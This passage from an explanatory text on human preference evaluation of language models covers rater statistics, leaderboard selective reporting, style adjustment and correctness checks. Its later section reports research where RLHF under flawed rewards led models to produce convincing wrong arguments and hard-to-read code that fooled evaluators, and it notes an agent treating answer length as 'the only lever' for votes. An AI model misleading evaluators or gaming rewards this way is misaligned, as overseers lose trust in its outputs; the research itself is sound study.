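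In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in safety ratings. They used a dataset in which 123 people all rated the same 350 conversations, and simulated a comparison between two models, one slightly worse than the other. They calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good.

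With 5,000 ratings, drawing new raters for each conversation, as if no rater had judged more than one, gave a p-value of 0.019. Keeping the same raters across conversations, as in the real data, gave 0.045. Ignoring the repeated raters would therefore have led to too much confidence in the result. In a second dataset, where the same people had rated batches of 20 social media comments, accounting for repeated raters raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result on one measure from 500 to 2,500.

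The same idea works for preference votes. A computer draws a random set of raters from the study, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and draws prompts the same way. It calculates the preference rate from the votes those raters cast on those prompts, then repeats the process at least a thousand times. The range of the middle 95% of the results gives a more realistic margin of error. This method requires an identifier for each rater, which many published datasets leave out.

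No margin of error accounts for the choice of prompts or raters. By collecting more votes from the same 40 contractors on the same customers' prompts, OpenAI would learn more about those contractors and customers, but little about anyone else.

### Strength of preference

Because a preference rate ignores how strong each preference is, the winning model can be worse on average. Suppose a tuned model's answers are better than the base model's by 1 point on 60% of prompts and worse by 3 points on the other 40%. It wins the vote by 60% to 40%, but the average difference in value is

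0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

People who use the tuned model for all of these prompts would be worse off overall. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make the same objection to pairwise tests, arguing that people may prefer overall the model that loses more comparisons if the other model occasionally fails very badly. For example, a model that usually gives slightly clearer medical advice but sometimes recommends a dangerous dose could have a high preference rate.

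Testers can ask raters how strong each preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants use what they remember about a person, participants could call one answer "much better" or "slightly better" than the other, or say the two were about the same. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of the cases they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better".

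The sample is small, and some of the changed votes may have become ties, but the result suggests that strong preferences are more reliable as well as more important. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the "much better" cases. This reduces noise but changes what the test measures, because it leaves out prompts where the answers were close. Reporting the number of votes in each category keeps information about both strong preferences and close cases. Counting a strong preference as two or three votes would give a single number, but there is no obvious way to choose the weight.

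### Raters who want different things

The same problem arises when people, rather than prompts, differ in how much they gain or lose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that helps American high school students apply to college. The company that makes it asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training on their votes teaches the assistant to leave the grant out.

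Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point when the answer mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 points. The answer with the grant gets only 20% of the votes, but it is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points more on average than the answer without it. If the minority gained only 2 points, the votes would be the same, but the answer with the grant would be worth 0.4 points less on average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a vote but is missing from the data "hidden context". Here it is the student's income, but it could also be a rater's mood or how they read the instructions. They prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always rank answers by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes.

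They also prove that a reward model trained on such votes ranks answers by their Borda count if it uses the Bradley–Terry formula and every pair of answers appears equally often. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. This ranking can differ from a majority vote. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins a majority vote, but B has the highest Borda count, at 70% to A's 60%.

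| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score because everyone prefers B to C. But A would get 60% of the votes in a preference test against B. The reward model would also rank A first if C weren't among the answers. So including an answer that nobody ranks first can change which answer RLHF teaches a model to give.

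Preference votes rank answers by average value under some conditions, such as when raters' individual opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer. That assumption may be reasonable for minor differences in taste, but it fails in the Pell Grant example, where the answer with the grant divides users much more than the alternative does. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn against always favouring the people with the strongest preferences, because satisfying an extreme minority can be dangerous. Under a Borda count, raters may also have a reason to misreport their preferences.

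Their remedy is to train reward models that predict a range of values for each answer. They tested this on Anthropic's public collection of votes, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of votes scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. One of the new models, which scored each answer by the low end of its range, rated the harmful answer higher 13% of the time and was only two percentage points less accurate at predicting which answer raters found more helpful.

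The simplest step for a tester is to report separate rates for groups and criteria that might conflict. An overall rate of 80% could mean that everyone prefers the model most of the time, or that one person in five nearly always gets worse answers from it.

### Reporting the best result

A company may test several versions of a model and publish only the best result, which tends to overstate the true preference rate. Suppose ten versions are equally good, with a true rate of 85%, and the tester measures each with a standard error of 2 points. The highest of ten results drawn from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the published rate would be about 88% on average. With two versions, it would be about 1 point too high on average.

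Testers can exaggerate a preference rate if they use the same votes to choose the best of several model versions and to measure its rate. The published margin of error doesn't account for this, because it describes a single test. The same exaggeration can occur when testers try several sets of prompts, sampling settings or ways of counting ties and report the most favourable result. They can avoid it by choosing a version with one set of votes and measuring its preference rate with new votes.

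*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that selective reporting distorted Chatbot Arena's rankings. The site let companies test unreleased models under false names and publish only the score of the version they released. The researchers found that Meta tested 27 such models between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten. They found none from academic laboratories.

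To measure the effect, the researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the company Cohere. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. On the arena's scale, a model with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times for each loss, so the 17-point gap between the identical copies corresponds to a preference rate of about 52%. A small difference in preference can therefore move a model several places.

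The researchers also simulated the advantage of testing many versions, but their results are inconsistent. They report about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It calculates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fades as new votes come in. It also says that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, so their scores don't show a real difference.

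A rough calculation supports the operators' figure. With 3,000 evenly split votes per version, the standard error is about 6 points on the arena's scale. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions would be overrated by about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, which corresponds to a preference rate of 52%. The simulated gains are larger because they include real differences between versions. A company that finds and releases its best version has a better model by the arena's standard.

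But the overlapping intervals also support part of the researchers' case. The identical copies' scores differed only by luck, and a company that could publish only the higher score would have benefited from it. LMArena partly accepted this point and promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after its release, if the company had tested more than ten models at once.

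The two sides also disagree about who has access to private testing. LMArena says that any developer may test as many versions as the site can handle, and that it published this policy in March 2024. Singh and colleagues say the practice was undisclosed and available only to preferred companies. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena is defending its own policy and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site. The NeurIPS conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still reports that one provider tested 27 private versions.

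Another complaint is that companies can train their models on data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of its votes and prompts. When the researchers raised the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters. The experiment does show that training on prompts like those in a test can greatly improve a model's score on it.

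### A few decisive votes

Huang and colleagues examined how many votes they would have to remove to change the top of a ranking. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated every score. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

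Both votes were surprising losses for GPT-4-1106-preview, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the less likely a loss was, the more it affects the model's score. A loss to an equal opponent has a weight of 0.5, while a loss when the model had a 95% chance of winning has a weight of 0.95. A careless or unusual vote for a weak model can therefore affect scores more than an ordinary vote between two leaders.

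This is a worst case, because the researchers chose which votes to remove. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. MT-Bench was much more stable, and its leader changed only after the researchers removed 92 of its 3,355 human votes (2.7%). Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's expert raters and carefully written questions may explain its stability, though MT-Bench also compared only six models.

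Large leads are much harder to erase by removing votes. If InstructGPT's 85% came from 540 comparisons, it won 459 and lost 81, so someone would have to remove 378 of its wins, or 70% of all the votes, to tie it with GPT-3.

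## Separating content from length and formatting

In OpenAI's 2020 summary study, raters preferred a 1.3B RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones in 61% of comparisons, versus 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. But the RLHF models had also learned to write longer summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues recognized that length could account for much of the models' lead.

The researchers wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. A summary close to that limit can cover more of a Reddit post than a 30-token one. Whether the longer summary is better depends on how much the reader values brevity, which the researchers describe as an arbitrary choice. In their instructions, they ranked conciseness fifth of six qualities.

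"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" estimated the effect of length with a logistic regression that predicted each rater's vote from the sources of the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gave the predicted preference rate for summaries of equal length. This adjustment lowered the RLHF models' preference rates against human summaries by about 5 percentage points, but the 6.7B model still won about 65% of the time. At that size, length explained about a third of the gap between the RLHF and SFT models. The RLHF model also did better than the SFT model at every summary length.

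### The adjustment formula

This kind of calculation is called a style adjustment. It estimates what the preference rate would be if the two answers had the same length, the same formatting, or both. It adds one term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ((a − b) + γ × s)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and a − b is again the gap between the models' scores. The style difference between the two answers is s, and γ measures how strongly it predicts votes. For length, s can be the natural logarithm of A's length divided by B's. A program fits the scores and γ to the votes at the same time, and the tester then sets s to zero.

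Suppose raters prefer a tuned model 70% of the time, its answers are 1.5 times as long as its rival's, and γ is 1. The log-odds of 70% are 0.847 and the logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so the adjusted rate is

σ(0.847 − 1 × 0.405) = σ(0.442) ≈ 61%

When γ is 1, the odds of winning rise in proportion to length, so an answer 1.5 times as long would beat an otherwise equal one 60% of the time. The length-adjusted win rate depends heavily on the estimate of γ, and would be 66% with γ at 0.5 but 51% with γ at 2.

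InstructGPT's preference rates are not adjusted for length, but the formula shows how large a difference in length would explain them. With γ at 1, length alone would produce the 85% rate over GPT-3 if InstructGPT's answers were 5.7 times as long. It would produce the 73.4% rate over the SFT model if they were 2.8 times as long, which is more plausible because the SFT model learned from short examples.

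The program can estimate γ because relative length varies from prompt to prompt. A model that usually writes longer answers than its rival will sometimes write shorter ones, and the regression measures how its win rate changes with relative length. If its answers were always exactly 1.5 times as long as its rival's, no number of votes between those two models could show how much of its lead came from length.

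### Bold text, length and vocabulary in French votes

Public arenas have enough votes to adjust for several features at once. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, did this for Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They started with 137,293 French-language votes that had a clear winner. The analysis with the most features used 127,092 of those votes, covering 116 models. They measured only the text on the screen when the user voted.

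The table shows how an answer's odds of winning changed when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than usual, relative to the other answer. The last column converts that change into a preference rate between two models with equal scores.

| Feature | Change in odds | Preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
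| Headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Lists | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |

Vocabulary variety is the average share of distinct words in a moving window of 50 words, a measure that hardly depends on total length. Each effect is small, but an answer one standard deviation ahead in vocabulary variety, bold text and length would win about 58% of the time against one from a model with the same score.

The separate figures are less certain than the table suggests. Long answers also tend to have more lists and bold text, so the estimate for each feature depends on which others the regression includes. When the researchers considered bold text alone, it was associated with 27% higher odds that an answer would be preferred. This fell to 19% when they added other formatting, and to 11% when they also added length and language. For lists, the figure fell from 16.8% to 1.7%.

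The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. Among OpenAI's models, gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's website also offers a style adjustment, which in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Expecting GPT-5.3 to lead is not independent evidence for the adjusted ranking, so Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use arena votes. The rank correlation with the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, was 0.72 without adjustment, 0.70 after adjustment for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, though each difference could be due to chance.

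So there is no evidence that the adjusted rankings track capability better. The comparison is incomplete because the Epoch index covered only 38 of the models, which did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium. Benchmarks are also an imperfect standard here, because an adjustment could isolate what users think of the content without bringing the ranking closer to scores in mathematics or programming.

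### Answer length in RSI Arena

In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), every competing model came from the same base model, so differences between them came from tuning. Ten AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had up to six days to turn an NVIDIA base model with about 30 billion parameters into an assistant. The agents chose the data and wrote the training code themselves. All ten used supervised fine-tuning, and six then trained their models on preference data.

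Conference attendees and online visitors asked questions and voted for the answer they preferred from two unnamed models. The votes compared the ten new models and NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own tuned version of the base model. The base model was tested on the benchmarks but not included in the votes, so the study doesn't show how often people preferred the tuned models to it.

Huang and colleagues calculated how far a model's score had moved from the base model's towards NVIDIA Instruct's on each of 12 benchmarks. They called the median of these 12 figures the model's progress, then compared both progress and answer length with the human ratings.

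| Rank correlation across the ten models | Unadjusted human rating | Style-adjusted human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark progress | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Median answer length | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The length of each model's answers predicted the human ranking about as well as the benchmark results did. With ten models, the difference between 0.73 and 0.78 means little. Length still correlated with the ratings after the adjustment, perhaps because the agents that trained better models also taught them to give fuller answers, or because the adjustment removed too little.

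The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Its share rose from 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. With γ at 1, as in the earlier example, the formula would predict at least 87% for that last group, so this value is probably too high for such large differences in length.

Adjusting for length and formatting also nearly eliminated the gap at the top. On the same scale as Chatbot Arena's ratings, NVIDIA Instruct led the model trained by GPT-6 Astra by 1,182 to 1,161 before the adjustment. Afterward, their ratings were 1,094 and 1,095. Chatbot Arena's public leaderboard, now at Arena.ai, has shown ratings adjusted in this way by default since May 2025.

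In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had come last, with a median answer of 61 tokens. The new version's median was 508 tokens, and its adjusted rating rose by 172 points relative to NVIDIA Instruct's, which raised its expected win rate against NVIDIA Instruct from 23% to 45% for answers of the same style. Its benchmark progress rose by only 4 percentage points. Across all ten models, changes in human ratings and in benchmark progress were unrelated (correlation −0.19).

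Some models improved or held their place without writing longer answers. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points with answers of about the same length, and the Astra-trained model stayed level with NVIDIA Instruct although its median answer shrank from 519 tokens to 305. Another agent, however, concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever" and changed its system prompt and training answers to encourage longer responses.

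### Whether length is a bias

These results fit two explanations. Raters may take length and formatting as signs of effort and reward them even when they add nothing. If so, the adjustment removes a bias. Or longer answers may win because they are more complete, and formatted ones because they are easier to use. In that case, the adjustment removes part of what makes an answer good.

The DeepSeek-trained model's short answers support the second explanation. In the first stage, a fifth of its answers had fewer than 150 characters, which is too short to explain much. Users who wanted an explanation had good reason to prefer almost any fuller answer. An agent that responded by writing more may have been fixing a real fault, even though the improvement would hardly show on benchmarks that require only a final answer.

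In an experiment relevant to both explanations, Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to improve existing summaries. Other raters then compared each edited summary with the original without knowing which was which.

| Type of edit | People preferred the edit | 6.7B reward model preferred the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Made the summary longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |
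| All edits | 85.6% | 83.7% |

When someone had shortened a summary to improve it, people preferred the shorter version about three quarters of the time, so they did not simply pick the longer text. They preferred longer edits even more often, but this need not be a bias toward length, since adding a missing fact may improve a summary more than trimming a phrase. The averages imply that people trying to improve these summaries made them longer about three quarters of the time.

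The reward model matched people's judgments on edits that lengthened the text, but it was ten percentage points less likely than people to prefer improvements that shortened it. Training a model on this reward would encourage brevity less than training it directly on the raters' judgments. RLHF can therefore make answers longer than raters want, even if the raters' own preference for length is reasonable.

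In the study's news summary comparisons, raters gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 out of 7 and the human-written summary 5.54. The three sentences were about 50% longer. Adjusting for this difference lowered their score to 5.68, which removed about four fifths of their lead.

The researchers then read 20 cases where raters had strongly preferred the three sentences. In 13 of them, the human summary omitted a key point of the article, and in 10 it added information that was not in the article. Adding such information has little to do with length, but omitting a key point is one of the main ways a short summary can be worse, so adjusting for length may discount that fault.

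### Adjusting too much or too little

A regression can show that longer answers win more often, but not why. Suppose raters care only about how many useful points an answer makes. The tuned model makes six points in 300 words and the other model makes four in 200. Longer answers will win more often, so γ will be positive, although no rater cares about length itself. The adjusted rate then describes a hypothetical version of the tuned model that stops after 200 words. This helps show which model makes better use of a fixed space, but it understates how much users would gain from the actual tuned model.

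Applying a γ from one kind of comparison to another can adjust the win rate in the wrong direction. A raw base model often continues after its answer until it reaches the token limit. Suppose its text is three times as long as the tuned model's, and the tuned model wins 85% of the time. With γ at 1, the formula would treat the extra text as an advantage for the base model and raise the tuned model's rate to 94%. But the extra text probably lost the base model votes, so the raw rate was already too high.

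An adjustment can also remove too little, because it covers only measured features. The usual adjustments ignore tone, for instance, although assertive wording can make errors harder to notice. A feature that never varies within a model is also a problem. If one model always uses headings and the others never do, the regression can't separate the effect of the headings from the effect of the model.

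A single γ also averages over different situations, so it would overcorrect in some and undercorrect in others. On Compar:IA, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of being preferred when answers were shorter than the median, but only 6.3% higher odds when they were longer. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds on programming requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing tasks, and these effects nearly cancelled out overall. Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds when users voted after one exchange and 3.1% higher odds when they voted later.

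The effect of length can vary greatly even within one study. Among Stiennon and colleagues' news summaries, those from the 1.3B RLHF model averaged 166 characters and scored 1.28 points higher on the 7-point scale for each extra 100 characters. The human-written summaries averaged 314 characters and scored 0.14 points higher for each extra 100. Chen and colleagues found that people also differ in how much they reward length. A correction that suits the average rater will therefore be wrong for many individuals.

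In small tests, γ itself is also uncertain. In RSI Arena's first stage, which had 795 usable votes, the estimated weight of length was 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.37. That interval includes zero and extends to more than twice the estimate. In the second stage, the estimate was 0.39. These weights are based on a different measure of relative length, so they can't replace γ in the earlier example.

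Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side. The raw rate describes the answers people saw, and the difference between the two shows how much the result depends on the adjustment. A tester should also name the features in the adjustment and give their estimated weights. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether an adjusted rate of 61% reflects a small difference in style with a large weight or a large difference with a small weight.

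### Experiments that rewrite answers

A tester can find out whether a feature itself wins votes by changing it and keeping the rest of the answer the same. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to add more of one feature at a time, for instance by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases.

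Rewriting can also change the wording in other ways, so comparing this version with the original would be unfair. The researchers instead had the model rewrite it again to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites, since both carried the side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided.

On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36). Although the reward models had learned from human preferences, they favored these features more than people did when the features varied on their own. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

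Lists were an exception. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers was structured, people chose it 65.5% of the time, though the answers also differed in other ways. People also tended to prefer lists in the rewritten pairs, and the reward models agreed with them more often about lists than about any other feature. So raters seem to like structure for itself, and a tuned model may win some votes just by using lists. It is still unclear whether this is a bias, because a list can make the same content easier to follow.

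A regression on existing votes could not have separated the effects of content and length. If good answers tend to be both long and accurate, raters who reward accuracy will also seem to reward length. When the tester decides which version is longer, accuracy should not differ systematically between the versions.

In practice, the separation is imperfect. In one example, about the benefits of exercise, the longer answer is wordier, but it also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, neither of which is in the short version, so some of the supposed padding is information. Another problem matters more for interpreting preference rates. Padding experiments measure how raters respond to empty words, while a tuned model's longer answers may contain more substance. Even if raters dislike padding, they may not prefer shortened versions of the tuned model's answers.

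Bharadwaj and colleagues also show that a correction can go too far. They trained the reward models on new examples in which the answer with more of a feature always lost. The models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. But for lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already matched people's preference for lists and now learned to penalize them.

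A tester could use the same idea to check a preference rate. Before showing the tuned model's answers to raters, a program would remove the bold text, headings and list markers from a random half of them. If the tuned model won 85% of comparisons with its formatting and 80% without it, formatting would account for 5 percentage points. With about 440 comparisons in each half, the margin of error on that difference would also be 5 points. Zilinskas and colleagues propose a similar experiment for arenas. Length is harder to test this way, because shortening an answer usually removes content too.

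### Word choice

Tuned models also favour certain words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had Meta's Llama 3.2-3B Base and its tuned version continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The adjective "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

To test whether raters like the words that tuning had made more common, the researchers had the tuned model write up to 500 versions of the same abstract from a list of keywords. They discarded versions with notorious words such as "delve". For each of 30 abstracts, they then chose one version with many of the more common words and one with few. The two versions averaged 105 and 104 words, so length could hardly explain a preference.

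Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people in countries of the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there. After they removed careless participants, 4,039 votes remained. The version with more of the favoured words received 52.4% of them. Juzek and Ward suggest that RLHF and similar training may turn this slight preference into a much larger change in vocabulary.

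The result is statistically significant if every vote is independent, but each person judged up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 votes. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts. It gives the same 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. The result is therefore only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, so it could be chance. With this model, the researchers tested whether the rate differs from zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%.

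The versions were also separate texts, selected from many, so they may have differed in more than vocabulary, such as in sentence structure or choice of details. In pairs where the wordier version contained "nuanced", that version won only 46.6% of votes, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Participants may have recognized the word as typical of AI, though the researchers noticed the difference in votes only after the experiment.

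Even if the 52.4% figure is accurate, this kind of word choice would explain little of a large preference rate. A 52.4% preference rate has log-odds of about 0.1, compared with 1.73 for InstructGPT's 85%. Word choice could matter more between two tuned models that are nearly tied.

### Asking raters to allow for length

A tester can also ask raters to take length into account, instead of correcting the votes afterwards. OpenAI researchers did this when they trained GPT-3 to summarize whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). Their raters answered the question "how good is this summary, given that it is X words long?" One reason was to prevent the model from learning to write the longest summary the limit allowed, which would happen if raters preferred longer ones.

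Having raters account for length has an advantage over a regression, because raters can see whether the extra words are useful. They can lower the score of a long summary that repeats itself without penalizing one that adds an important turn in the plot. They can also judge each text separately, instead of applying the same length correction to a short poem and a legal explanation.

Asking raters to judge an answer relative to its length requires them to make a difficult judgment consistently. To decide how good a summary is for its 200 words, they have to imagine what a good 200-word summary would contain. Some will penalize length heavily and others will ignore the instruction, and a tester can't tell from the votes alone who did which. The tester could check whether the instruction has an effect overall by giving a random half of the raters the usual question instead and comparing how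 often the longer answer wins in each half.

The instruction also changes what the preference rate measures. A rater may think a 100-word answer is excellent for its length and still prefer to receive a 300-word one. Wu and colleagues wanted each book summary to be five to ten times shorter than its source. A general assistant has no such target, and the right length depends on who is asking. If the test prompts state a length, such as "in two sentences" or "in about 300 words", raters can judge both answers against the same request.

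## Checking preferences against correctness

Adjusting for style can't show which of two answers is true. For that, testers need tasks with known answers, such as exam questions or programs they can run. They record whether each answer is correct and, separately, whether raters approve of it.

Suppose c is the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that raters approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

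approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f

Approval can rise either because the model is right more often or because raters accept more of its mistakes, and the approval rate alone doesn't show which.

In a pairwise test, the tester can count how often raters choose the correct answer when only one of the two is correct. If raters choose it in 60 of 100 such comparisons, they are doing little better than guessing, however high the overall preference rate is.

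### An experiment with known answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran this kind of check before and after reinforcement learning. They used reading questions from the QuALITY dataset, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens, and programming problems from APPS, which averages 34 automatic tests per problem.

For each reading question, the researchers kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. For each programming problem, a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests.

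The "before" models had already been through supervised fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B on example answers with arguments and Deepseek-Coder-7B on correct programs. The experiment therefore measures only the effect of reinforcement learning, not the full difference between a base model and a tuned one.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and once with one that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in APPS. They based this on a pilot study in which evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators. True correctness correlated with the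 verdicts at only 0.49.

Thirty-five people from Upwork judged the reading answers. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write tests and run the code. No evaluator knew which model had produced an answer. Evaluators gave their confidence that each answer was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval.

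| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Approval of wrong answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from the trained model getting different questions wrong.

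The approval formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of the answers are correct both before and after training, and evaluators approve 70% of the correct ones. With the figures for wrong answers from the first row, approval is

before: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 41.0% = 55.5%

after: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 65.1% ≈ 67.6%

Approval would rise by 12 points even though the model got no more questions right. The actual rise in that setting was 6.0 points, which suggests that evaluators also approved fewer of the correct answers after training. Their error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. This may be partly because "not sure" counted as disapproval, and so as an error whenever the answer was right.

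Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result. People also tried at least as hard when judging the trained models. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's (558 seconds against 540).

Before training, a wrong argument might begin by defending one choice and end by defending the other, which made the mistake easy to spot. After training, wrong arguments were more consistent, and wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

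Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had evaluators judge these models' answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong answers rose far less than under the original rewards. So the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, were probably the main reason the mistakes became so convincing.

In that experiment, overall approval rose only slightly or fell. The reading model had no incentive to argue well, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. A tester who looked only at approval would have missed an improvement in correctness.

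### The dispute over the training setup

The experiment has obvious limitations. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, the time limits were short, and one of the rewards consisted of two simple tests instead of human votes. Evaluators also judged one answer at a time, so the approval figures are not preference rates.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) raises a more serious objection to how the researchers trained the reading models. It examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage, so they could score only how an argument sounded. The model being trained received a passage cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions no longer had a clear answer, according to GPT-4o.

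The SFT model already chose answer B 88.5% of the time. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. A model that gives one letter this often can still earn more reward by arguing better, even though it can't learn to choose the right answer.

The researchers then corrected the setup for the reward based on Chatbot Arena votes, giving both the model and the reward model the full passage. They also switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can process longer texts, and had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

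With the passages cut again and the other changes kept, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Cutting the passages therefore explains most of the lack of improvement, but the newer model or the new instructions also made a difference.

The programming experiment had a milder version of the same problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were incomplete, and the 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model.

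Wen's team defends the design in a reply printed with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They say they withheld the passage to imitate human judges who don't have time to check a long article, and that common training software also cuts off long inputs. But the critics point out that the original paper never mentions these choices and that it describes its training as standard practice.

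The critics are more convincing about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, since a developer would normally give both models the text in question. Their correction is also evidence that a reward learned from preference votes can make a model more accurate. However, they tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

The results from the human evaluators hold despite the dispute. With the passage in front of them, evaluators approved most of the trained models' wrong answers to reading questions, and approval rose without a matching gain in correctness. How often this happens in commercial models remains an open question.

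### Confident wording and missed errors

Raters also overlook factual errors in answers from models without this training. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers mark specific errors in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A second group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The second group may have cared about facts but missed the errors.

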